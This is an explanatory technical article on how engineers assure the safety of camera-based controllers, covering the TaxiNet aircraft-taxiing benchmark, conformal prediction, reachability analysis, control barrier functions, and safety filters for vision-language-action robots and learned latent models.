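# Assuring the safety of vision-based control: formal verification, online monitoring, safe reinforcement learning and safety filters

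## What is vision-based control, and why is its safety hard to assure?

Vision-based control means controlling a machine using camera images. A car that keeps to its lane, an aircraft that follows the painted line of a runway and a robot that picks an apple can all work this way. A neural network usually sits between the camera and the steering or motors. It is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to example data. Cameras are cheap, and their images contain a lot of information about the surroundings. But safety is hard to prove because the established methods need a mathematical description of every part of the control system, and engineers have no formula for the images a camera will produce.

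Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, break such a system into four parts. A camera takes a picture of the scene. A perception network turns the picture into an estimate of the machine's state, i.e. the few physical quantities, such as position and speed, that determine how it moves next. A controller turns the estimate into an action, e.g. a steering angle. The dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action, then carry the machine to a new place, where the camera takes a different picture. Engineers speak of a closed loop because each action affects the next image, and so the next action. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

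x_{k+1} = D(x_k, C(P(x_k, e_k)))

which is easiest to read from the inside outwards. P, the camera, produces an image from the state x_k and from e_k, which stands for everything else in the scene, such as the weather or the look of the car ahead. C, the controller with its network, computes an action from the image, and D, the dynamics, gives the next state.

Vision-based controllers come in two forms. A modular controller first estimates the state, then passes the estimate to an ordinary control rule. An end-to-end controller maps pixels directly to actions. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* that this direct mapping limits information loss, but it also leaves engineers with no intermediate estimate to compare with the true state. Vision-language-action models are end-to-end controllers. These large networks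 take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and output robot actions.

The state of a kitchen or a busy street is hard to describe with a short list of quantities. Designers can instead use a network to compress the images into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and train a world model to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. (Some authors also use "world model" for a network that generates images from physical states.) The numbers in a latent state typically have no physical meaning, so there is no obvious way to express a condition like "at least a metre from the kerb" in terms of them.

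Whether a system is safe, under any controller, depends on two sets of states. The failure set contains the states that count as failures, such as collisions. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from given starting states within a given time, however the scene changes during that time. The system is safe for that time if the two sets share no states. Verification tools can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute an overapproximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the overapproximation shares no states with the failure set, the system is safe. An overlap doesn't settle whether the system is safe, because the system may be unable to reach any of the shared states.

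### An aircraft that taxies by camera

Much of the research in this area uses one small example, TaxiNet, in which an aircraft uses a camera on its right wing to taxi along a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the original, an experimental system that Boeing built for a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Boeing required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Several later studies use a smaller version, with a flight simulator in place of a real airfield. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes this version in full.

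Its state has two components. The crosstrack position p is the distance in metres from the centreline, positive on one side and negative on the other. The heading error θ is the angle between the direction in which the aircraft points and the direction of the runway. The speed stays at 5 m/s, and the failure set begins 10 m to either side of the centreline, at the edges of the runway. Software crops the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each picture, converts it to grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels in a way that favours the brightest spots, so that the thin painted lines survive. From these 128 numbers the network estimates p and θ, and a fixed rule computes the steering angle φ from the two estimates:

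φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The angles are in degrees and p is in metres. (Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, put the first gain at 0.013 radians per metre, which is the same 0.74 degrees.) For the motion, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, give two rates of change:

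dp/dt = v sin θ, and dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) specifies that the benchmark's controller sets the steering angle once a second and holds it, while the motion advances in steps of 0.05 seconds.

### From one wrong estimate to a wrong course

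Suppose the aircraft is 4 m off the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, so p = 4 and θ = 0. A correct estimate gives a steering angle of −0.74 × 4 = −2.96°. Since v/L equals 1 per second, the heading turns by almost the same angle over the next second, and the aircraft moves about 12 cm back towards the centreline. The table compares this result with the results of two wrong estimates of p. The heading estimate is correct in every case.

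| Estimate of p | Steering angle | Heading after 1 s | Sideways movement in that second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m (correct) | −2.96° | −2.96° | 12 cm towards the centreline |
| 1 m | −0.74° | −0.74° | 3 cm towards the centreline |
| −2 m | +1.48° | +1.48° | 6 cm away from it |

None of these seconds looks dangerous. Even when the estimate is on the wrong side of the centreline, an error of 6 m, the aircraft drifts only 6 cm. But it ends that second pointing outwards, so it drifts more in the next one. If the next estimate of p is again −2 m, the steering angle is 1.48 − 0.65 = 0.83°, and the aircraft drifts a further 16 cm.

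The size of this effect depends on how successive errors are related. Suppose the estimate of p is always 6 m too low. The rule stops steering when its estimates reach zero, which leaves the aircraft running parallel to the centreline, 6 m away from it. A constant position error thus displaces the aircraft by the full size of the error. A constant heading error also displaces it, by about 3 m for a 5° error in the estimate of θ.

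We therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy on single images whether the loop is safe. Suppose two networks are each wrong by exactly 2 m on every image, the first always to the same side and the second to alternate sides from one second to the next. On a test set of separate images, they have the same average absolute error. In the loop, the first network leaves the aircraft 2 m off the centreline, which breaches Boeing's requirement. With the second, the steering corrections cancel out, and the aircraft wavers by about 2 cm once it has settled.

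Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, showed how much the order of errors can matter. In 400 random simulations of their taxiing controller, which used different steering gains, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then searched for sequences of small image changes that would cause failure. With each pixel's change limited to 3.5% of the brightness range, they found a sequence that took the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline in 21 one-second steps. It turned the aircraft right and then sharply left; pushing the network's output in one direction throughout was not enough. Random changes under the same limit never took the aircraft beyond 5 m, even with the worst of 5,000 samples chosen at each step. The usual robustness test measures how far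 a small change to one image can move the network's output, so it does not account for the order of changes.

Boeing's original system also failed without deliberately chosen disturbances, which are harsher than the conditions on most runways. Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 runs with random weather, daylight hours and starting positions. The aircraft got within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stayed there in only 55% of runs, and it left the runway in 9%. When they repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement. So the steering rule was adequate, and the failures came from perception errors, many of which later disappeared with retraining.

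### Why nobody can write down the images

An obvious remedy would be to prove that the perception error, the difference between the estimated and the true state, stays below some limit on every possible image of the runway, but that set of images is hard to specify. The range of states is easy to specify, for example p between −10 and 10 m and θ between −10° and 10°. For images, Katz and colleagues observe that one would have to define all the arrays of pixels that look like a runway. The same p and θ give different images at noon and at dusk, under cloud and in sunshine, beside a painted dash and in the gap between two, and no equation describes them all. Geometric camera models exist for simple scenes of known shapes, but Cai and colleagues consider them inapplicable to complex scenes.

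Checking every possible image is also infeasible. Katz and colleagues could divide the range of each of the two state variables into 128 intervals and check all 16,384 combinations. But even if each of the 128 pixels in TaxiNet's tiny images could only be dark or bright, there would be 2^128 possible images, a number with 39 digits.

Another difficulty is that safety is a property of states, while the controller receives pixels. "Stay on the runway" is a condition on p, but the true p is not available during operation unless another sensor, such as GPS, supplies it, and an aircraft with a reliable second source would hardly depend on the network. Without such a source, any onboard check that compares p with the 10 m limit has to use the same estimate whose errors it is meant to catch.

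### A bound from data: conformal prediction

Where there is no equation, engineers can still measure errors. Conformal prediction turns held-out errors, meaning errors on images not used in training, into a bound that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule. For N held-out errors sorted from small to large and an accepted risk α, the bound is the error in place (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 held-out position errors and an accepted risk of 5%, 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, the next one will be at most 1.2 m with a probability of at least 95%.

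If nothing sets the new error apart from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 95. This holds regardless of how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

The bound holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the joint probability of the old errors and the new one stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from the same conditions meet this requirement, but vision-based control tends to violate it. One reason is that conditions change. Boeing's original TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning, so 99 errors recorded at eleven o'clock would give a poor bound for seven o'clock. Another is that the images from a single run depend on one another, because the error at one moment affects where the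 aircraft is at the next.

A common workaround is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the risk among the steps, which Geng and colleagues describe as too conservative for long runs. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets 0.25%. At that level 99 errors are too few, because the bound would have to be the 100th smallest. The engineer needs 399 runs to get any bound, and with 399 the bound is the largest error seen at that step. More recent methods treat a whole run as one data point, since separate runs can be exchangeable even though the steps within them are not.

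Even with exchangeability, the 95% is an average over all conditions in the data. Perception error often varies with the state, so errors near the edge of the runway may exceed the bound far more than 5% of the time even when the bound holds overall.

### Four places to intervene

Tabbara and colleagues name four approaches to the safety of vision-based control. In formal verification, engineers try to prove before deployment, from a model of the whole loop, that no reachable state lies in the failure set. Online monitoring uses a separate component to watch the system during operation and raise an alarm if failure seems likely. Safe reinforcement learning trains the controller by trial and error under a limit on unsafe behaviour, often formulated as a constrained Markov decision process, which caps an expected cost. Safety filtering places a component between the controller and the machine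 to check each proposed action and correct or replace it if it would lead towards failure, typically using a barrier function or a reachability value, either of which scores how safe a state is.

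## How does a safety filter keep a system safe, and what does it need from the camera?

A safety filter checks every action before the machine carries it out, so the guarantee comes from the filter alone. The controller that proposes the actions can be anything, including a neural network that nobody has analysed. This makes filters attractive for vision-based control, where the network is the hardest part to analyse. But a filter needs the state of the system as an input, and in a vision-based system that information usually comes from the camera too.

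*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, describes three parts that most filters share. The fallback controller ignores the task and can keep the system safe when starting from certain states. In a car, it may only brake. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. The intervention rule determines what happens if the action fails this check. Some filters hand over to the fallback controller, while others look for the passing action closest to the one proposed.

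The arrangement goes back at least to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running machines. A complex controller did the work, a simple and well-understood one stood ready, and a decision module switched to the simple one before the machine left the states from which it could recover. (In reinforcement learning, a filter of this kind is known as a shield.)

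The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the fallback controller can keep the system safe from its starting state. The filter passes a proposed action only if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the action fails this test, the filter can use the fallback controller's action instead, which also leads to a state from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. So the fallback controller can keep the system safe at every step, even if the filter never uses it. Hsu and colleagues prove this for any controller that proposes the actions.

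To avoid the failure set, the system must therefore also avoid states from which no action can prevent failure. A drone flying too fast towards a wall, for example, is unsafe before it hits anything because it can no longer avoid the crash. The main task in building a filter is to identify these states.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: where failure is unavoidable

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state x consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to a = 8 m/s². A margin function g(x) describes the failure set by being negative exactly when the system has failed. Here, g(x) = d.

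Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a second function, the value V(x), which is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller takes the best possible actions from now on. That smallest margin occurs either now or later, so

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

where u is the action and f, the dynamics, gives the next state. A computer solves this equation by starting with V = g everywhere and applying the right-hand side again and again. After one pass the values take account of failures one step ahead, after two passes of failures two steps ahead, and so on until they stop changing. From any state with V below zero, failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the maximal safe set, the largest set in which some controller can keep the system for ever. If wind or other disturbances act on the system, the equation also takes the minimum over them, so that V describes the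 worst case.

For the car, the best action is full braking, which takes v²/(2a) metres to bring it to a halt. The smallest future distance is therefore

V = d − v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 m. At 30 m from the obstacle, V is 5, so the car can stop with 5 m to spare. At 24 m, V is −1, and the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

The filter allows any action that keeps V at or above zero, and otherwise applies the action that makes V largest. No filter can interfere less and still guarantee safety. But if the controller keeps steering towards the edge of the safe set, the filter switches on and off repeatedly, which makes the motion jerky. V is also hard to compute when there are many variables. The usual method stores V on a grid, and with 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion.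 Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. TaxiNet has only two, but a robot arm among household objects needs far more than six.

### Control barrier functions: limiting how fast safety may shrink

A control barrier function does a similar job without having to describe the maximal safe set. It is a function h(x) that is at least zero on some set of states outside the failure set and for which, at every state in that set, some available action satisfies

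dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0; the simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but more slowly as it nears zero. With α(h) = γh, h is at least h(0)e^(−γt) after time t. If the system starts inside the set, this bound is never negative, so the system never leaves the set.

The filter then looks for the action closest to the proposed one, u_task, that meets the condition:

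minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action u, so dh/dt = p(x) + q(x)·u. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve in around a millisecond.

The function h = d − v²/(2a) is a valid barrier for the car. If u now stands for the chosen braking in m/s², the distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at rate vu/a, which gives dh/dt = −v + vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

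u ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

At 20 m/s with γ = 1 per second, the filter requires no braking at 45 m, at least 6 m/s² at 30 m and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. If the controller proposes 2 m/s² at 30 m, the filter raises it to 6 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of 7 m/s² unchanged. With γ = 4 per second, the filter requires braking only below 30 m, and the required braking then rises more steeply as the distance shrinks.

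For a machine with momentum, the barrier has to include speed. A depth camera could supply the distance d directly, but d alone would not work as a barrier here. Its rate of change is −v whatever the brakes are doing at that moment, so no action can satisfy the condition once the car is close and fast.

Real filters also act in discrete steps. Hsu and colleagues show that α(h) must then be smaller than h divided by the step length, so a filter running at 20 Hz needs γ below 20 per second. They neglect the error that builds up between steps, but note that practical filters usually add a small margin for it.

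Where V is smooth, it is itself a valid barrier function, as in the car example. According to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), this relation means that a valid barrier can certify at most the maximal safe set. A barrier that certifies much less will make the filter reject safe behaviour. Engineers have no general method for finding a good barrier, and according to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods work only for restricted classes of systems and scale badly.

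### Predictive filters: keeping an escape plan

A predictive filter checks each proposed action by simulation, so it doesn't need V or h computed in advance. At each step it simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback controller, and passes the action only if the simulated system reaches a known safe set, such as standing still, without failing on the way. Suppose the car's controller proposes to hold 20 m/s for another 0.1 seconds. The car would cover 2 m and then need 25 m to stop, so the filter passes the proposal if the road is clear for at least 27 m. Otherwise, the filter carries out the fallback plan it checked one step earlier. More elaborate versions search at each step for a new plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action, and add a margin around the plan for disturbances.

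This kind of filter suits a robot that explores with a camera. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in an unmapped but static place never collides if its filter allows only actions that leave it able to brake to a stop in space it has already seen to be free. Under this rule, a car that sees 40 m of clear road could drive at up to about 25 m/s. The proof assumes that the robot knows its exact position and that its vision system never marks occupied space as free.

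### What the guarantee assumes

All these filters need a dynamics model, which for the car includes the braking deceleration a = 8 m/s². On a wet road where the tyres allow only 5 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s is 40 m, and a filter that still uses 8 m/s² can start to brake 15 m too late. A barrier is also valid only if the machine has enough control authority to do what the condition requires, and the guarantee does not apply if the machine starts in a state where h is negative.

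The designers also have to specify the failure set, and the filter prevents only the failures they have expressed as a function of the state. Hsu and colleagues recommend treating all such assumptions as part of the operational design domain, the conditions that engineers designed the system for. A safety guarantee then means that the specified failures will not occur under those conditions.

The last requirement is knowledge of the state, which here comes from the camera. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so if the true distance to the obstacle is 24 m, a collision is already unavoidable. But if the vision system estimates the distance as 30 m, the filter calculates h = 30 − 25 = 5 and treats the state as safe. Both the Hamilton-Jacobi filter and the barrier filter with γ = 4 would then let the car continue without braking. If the estimate is always 6 m too long, the Hamilton-Jacobi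 filter starts to brake when the estimate is 25 m and the true distance is 19 m, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s even though the filter has worked as designed.

### A margin for perception error

If engineers know that the reading is never wrong by more than 6 m, they can design the filter for the worst case. A reading of 30 m could mean a true distance of 24 m, which gives h = −1, so the filter has to intervene earlier. However, the car then also brakes 6 m early when the reading is correct.

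Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to general systems. The true state x is unknown, but it lies within a distance ε of the estimate x̂. Their filter requires

p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

which is the ordinary barrier condition at the estimated state, made stricter by a term that grows with ε. The constant A limits how much p and α(h) together can change per unit of error in the state, and B does the same for q. The term also grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state distorts the predicted effect of a strong action more than that of a weak one. A hard swerve may therefore fail a check that a gentle one passes.

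When ε is too large, some states have no action that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues calculated the largest error allowable in each state and used it to guide the collection of training data, because the network needs more example images from states where the allowable error is small.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt. From the same starting point, the vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which assumed an error bound of ε = 0.2. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly over that bound. This caused no failure, but it shows that the bound was only an estimate, which the error could exceed even in a simulation with one fixed camera.

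The theory also makes the stronger assumption that the image depends only on the state and that the state can always be recovered from the image. This leaves out weather, light and anything else in the scene, which the first section's equation collected in e_k. The paper also notes that engineers often let the filter relax the condition at a high penalty so that the program always has a solution, but the relaxed filter may no longer enforce safety.

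An error bound is of no use once the object leaves the camera's view, but barrier functions can also keep the object in view. In *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), one vehicle follows another using a camera. Six barrier functions keep the leader inside the region where the camera can see it reliably, with one function for each boundary of that region. The proof assumes that the vehicle carries out every velocity command exactly.

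### Barriers on predicted images and learned maps

A barrier defined on the image adapts when somebody moves the furniture, whereas one defined on fixed obstacle positions becomes wrong. But an image-based barrier is difficult to use because the filter has to predict the next image to know how h will change after an action.

Tong, Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions*, used a neural radiance field to predict what the camera will see after an action. This is a network that engineers fit to pictures of a scene and that can then render the scene from new positions. Their filter treats the robot as safe if the smallest depth in the image, which is the distance to the nearest visible surface, stays above a chosen clearance. For each proposed action, the filter predicts the robot's next position, renders the depth image from there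 and checks that at least half of the present margin above the clearance would remain. If not, it tries ten random actions near the proposed one.

In a simulated test, a robot 2.5 m from a wall was told to drive straight at it at 1 m/s. The filter did not intervene until the robot was within 0.25 m of the wall, then brought it to a smooth stop. Checking a safe action took 0.01 seconds and checking a batch of ten alternatives took 0.095 seconds, just fast enough for ten decisions a second. An earlier planner based on radiance fields needed more than 80 seconds per decision and let the robot reach the wall. However, the new filter does not account for errors in the rendered scene, and its definition of safety excludes collisions with obstacles in the camera's blind spots.

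Gaussian splatting has since replaced radiance fields in much of this work. It represents a scene as a large collection of semi-transparent ellipsoids, and the distance from a robot to an ellipsoid is much easier to compute than a rendered image. Chen, Swann and colleagues (2024), in *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps*, gave each ellipsoid its own barrier condition and discarded about 99.9% of these conditions as redundant at each step. In their simulations, the filter was 20 to 50 times faster than the one by Tong and colleagues, which allowed major safety violations. They also flew a real drone that carried a colour camera and a depth sensor and built its map of 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids during the flight. A pilot repeatedly tried to crash it into obstacles in three set-ups and failed. In two of them, the drone entered the safety margin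 by 1 to 4 mm because its low-level controller did not follow the filter's commands exactly.

Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *Splat-CBF*, merged all the ellipsoids into a single smooth barrier. This cut the average computing time to 1 millisecond, from 64 milliseconds for the filter by Chen and colleagues. In 400 simulated trials, both filters kept the robot clear of obstacles in 99.5%. A setting allows for uncertainty in the map. Making it stricter kept the robot further from obstacles in every scene, but reduced the share of trials in which the robot got close to its goal from 93.3% to 83.5%.

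The same paper also addresses a conflict that arises when a robot maps as it goes. The places it most needs to look at are those where its map, and so its safety margin, is least reliable. A second barrier turns the camera towards informative views, and the filter can relax this barrier whenever it conflicts with avoiding a collision. In one simulated indoor scene, the robot reached its goal in 74 seconds, compared with 103 without the second barrier, because it had to slow down less often near poorly mapped obstacles.

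All of these guarantees cover only what is in the map, because an obstacle missing from it has no barrier. Chen and colleagues assume that the map is fairly accurate, and say that this assumption fails in some situations, particularly when objects move.

### Barrier layers for vision-language-action models

When a robot follows spoken or written instructions, what counts as an obstacle depends on the task. If the instruction is to pick up the black bowl, the filter must let the gripper touch the bowl but not the milk carton next to it.

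*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that can be added to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, uses the instruction and a camera image to name the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space. The software discards outliers, fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points, and represents the gripper with another ellipsoid. The barrier h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Distance alone is enough here because the motion model assumes the filter sets the gripper's velocity directly, ignoring momentum. Solving the quadratic program takes 0.36 milliseconds.

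The tests consisted of 1,600 episodes of existing simulated household tasks with obstacles added. The table gives the results for the robot's full range of movement, using the vision-language-action model π0.5 with and without AEGIS.

| | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no filter | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| All tasks, AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks only, no filter | 16.5% | 54.3% |
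| Long tasks only, AEGIS | 59.8% | 46.3% |

Overall, avoiding collisions helped the robot finish its work, since a toppled obstacle often blocked the target. On long tasks, however, the completion rate fell. According to the paper, the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model behaves erratically and may not recover. So a filter may make a controller worse at its task, even though the filter's guarantee holds for any controller.

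Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, although Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses it completely. They attribute the collisions mainly to violations of these assumptions: the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the object, or discarding the farthest 20% of points to clean up the point cloud removed part of the real object. Some collisions also involved the rest of the arm, which the filter does not cover.

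Language models are also too slow to run at every control step. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a common design in which a slow loop interprets the scene and the instruction about once a second, and a fast loop uses a barrier function to correct the actions. If an obstacle moves between two runs of the slow loop, the fast loop still uses the obstacle's old position.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, removed the slow loop. A vision-language-action model contains many attention heads, small units that weight parts of the image by relevance. The paper reports that one head, in the twelfth layer of π0.5, reliably weights the object the robot is about to reach for. The filter reads this head at every step, takes the object with the most weight as the target and treats everything else as an obstacle. When no object has a clear lead, it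 treats them all as obstacles. A separate network tracks where the objects are. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available at 20 Hz.

They compared it with a stand-in for AEGIS. This filter models a single obstacle and fixes its position at the start of the episode. It received the true position from the simulator, so it made no detection errors. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

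| | Still obstacle near the target | Still obstacle in the path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88% | 77% | 76% |
| Position fixed at the start | 18% | 24% | 71% |
| Attention-guided filter | 24% | 31% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter, while the attention-guided one cut collisions by more than half. With still obstacles, the attention-guided filter did somewhat worse than the fixed one in seven of eight comparisons, which is unsurprising because the fixed filter was given their exact positions. Collisions still occurred in roughly one episode in four, so the filter does not guarantee safety, and Park and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their filter uses a relaxed version of a condition that would rule out contact, and they describe the result as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. When the program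 has no solution, the filter commands the gripper to stop, which is a sensible fallback for a slow arm but does not prevent a moving obstacle from hitting it.

Both filters define failure as contact between the gripper and an ellipsoid. That definition does not cover failures such as spilling a drink or tearing a bag, so researchers have begun to learn filters for these in latent space, directly from images.

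## Can a safety filter be learned directly from images?

Engineers can train a safety filter directly on camera images, and such filters have prevented spills and collisions on real robots. However, the guarantee from the previous section does not apply to them. A conventional filter relies on a known state, known dynamics and an explicitly specified failure set, while a latent safety filter learns substitutes for all three from recorded data. An error in any of these substitutes can cause the filter to allow an unsafe action.

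### From images to a safety value

Most later work follows a method that *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) set out for failures such as spilling. In the paper's main test, a robot arm picks up an open bag of sweets. Nobody has a usable formula for how sweets move in a soft bag, but a person can easily see from an image whether any have fallen out.

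The engineers first train a world model on latent states z, which an encoder network computes from the camera images. For the bag, they used 1,300 recorded runs: 1,000 of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. People then label the images that show a failure, and a small classifier ℓ(z) learns to output positive numbers for safe latent states and negative ones for failures. This classifier replaces the margin function g from the previous section.

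The last step is to learn the safety value V as a function of z. A latent state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, far too many for a grid, so a network approximates V by reinforcement learning. It practises on runs that the world model generates, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets. The training target is

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a, and the discount γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 1 this would be the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again. The discount ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

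Discounting also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose ℓ is 1 for every safe latent state and −1 for every failure, and γ is 0.9. If failure is unavoidable and one step away, V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Two steps away it is −0.62, and from seven steps away it is positive, even though failure is still unavoidable. With γ = 0.98, V stays negative up to 34 steps before failure, or 2.3 seconds for a robot that makes 15 decisions a second.

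In operation, the filter uses the world model to predict the latent state after the proposed action. If V at that state is above a threshold ε, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback controller, which was trained to maximise V by the same reinforcement learning. In theory ε can be zero, but engineers set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real arm. In the example with γ = 0.9, this threshold would lengthen the warning from six steps to nine.

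Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car with only three state variables, so that they could compare it with the exact safe set, computed on a grid. The filter received images and the car's heading, and it classified 97.6% of states correctly. Its fallback controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a controller trained on the true state. But when the world model was trained on recorded runs without right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

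In a harder simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected nothing until the blocks had fallen at step 28, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20%. Another filter, which estimated the probability of a future failure, reached 22%, but at that setting it left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

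For the bag, the researchers used a controller that had learned from misleading demonstrations, in which people lifted a sealed bag by its closed end. With an open bag, this controller often spilled about 85% of the sweets. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, to about a quarter of 15 runs. In all but one of the runs that still had a spill, the arm lost less than 5% of the sweets. The filter also let a well-trained controller complete its task. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution for V would guarantee safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

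### Switching or correcting

Switching to the fallback controller can prevent a failure by preventing the task. If the arm has gripped the bag by the wrong end, the safest action is not to lift it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a smooth correction. Their filter looks for the action a closest to the proposed one that satisfies

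Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

Here Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking action a, a_safe is the fallback controller's action, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a_safe has a value of 0.6, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, the filter allows any action with a value of at least 0.52. The arm can then slide the bag along the table instead of stopping.

This approach works poorly with the values that the original method produces. The classifier's output, ℓ, jumps from one nearly constant level to another at the edge of the failure set, and V has the same shape. Most actions therefore have almost the same value until just before failure becomes unavoidable, so the filter cannot rank them by safety. The paper proves that the maximum steepness of V is at most proportional to that of ℓ, so a smoother ℓ gives a smoother V. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps the slope of ℓ near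 a chosen value between safe and failed latent states. In a simulated car test, this cut the largest jump in ℓ between successive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without changing the yes-or-no labels.

Another problem is that reinforcement learning normally collects its training data from the fallback controller. That controller may never grasp the bag, so the learned values of the task controller's actions are unreliable. The remedy was to take half of the generated runs from the task controller.

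Q is not linear in the action, so the filter cannot use a quadratic program. Instead, it samples actions and checks them all, which takes about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 samples. The table shows the results of 60 trials per method on the real arm.

| | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
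| Smooth correction, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth correction, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but those runs stalled instead. Smooth correction helped only when combined with the smoothed classifier. The remaining stalls all came from the same one of the three starting positions. From that position, the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations that the task controller's training data didn't cover, as AEGIS did on long tasks.

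### Choosing the vision model

The encoder determines what information reaches the filter. Training one from scratch takes a lot of robot data, so engineers often start from a pre-trained vision model, which has already learned to turn pictures into useful numbers from a large image collection. Tabbara and colleagues compared five: VC-1, R3M, ResNet-50 and two versions of DINOv2. DINOv2 divides an image into patches. The version they call DINO keeps the numbers for every patch, about 75,000 in total, while DINO-CLS keeps only one short summary of the whole image. They also trained two encoders of their own, one together with the world model and one together with the filter.

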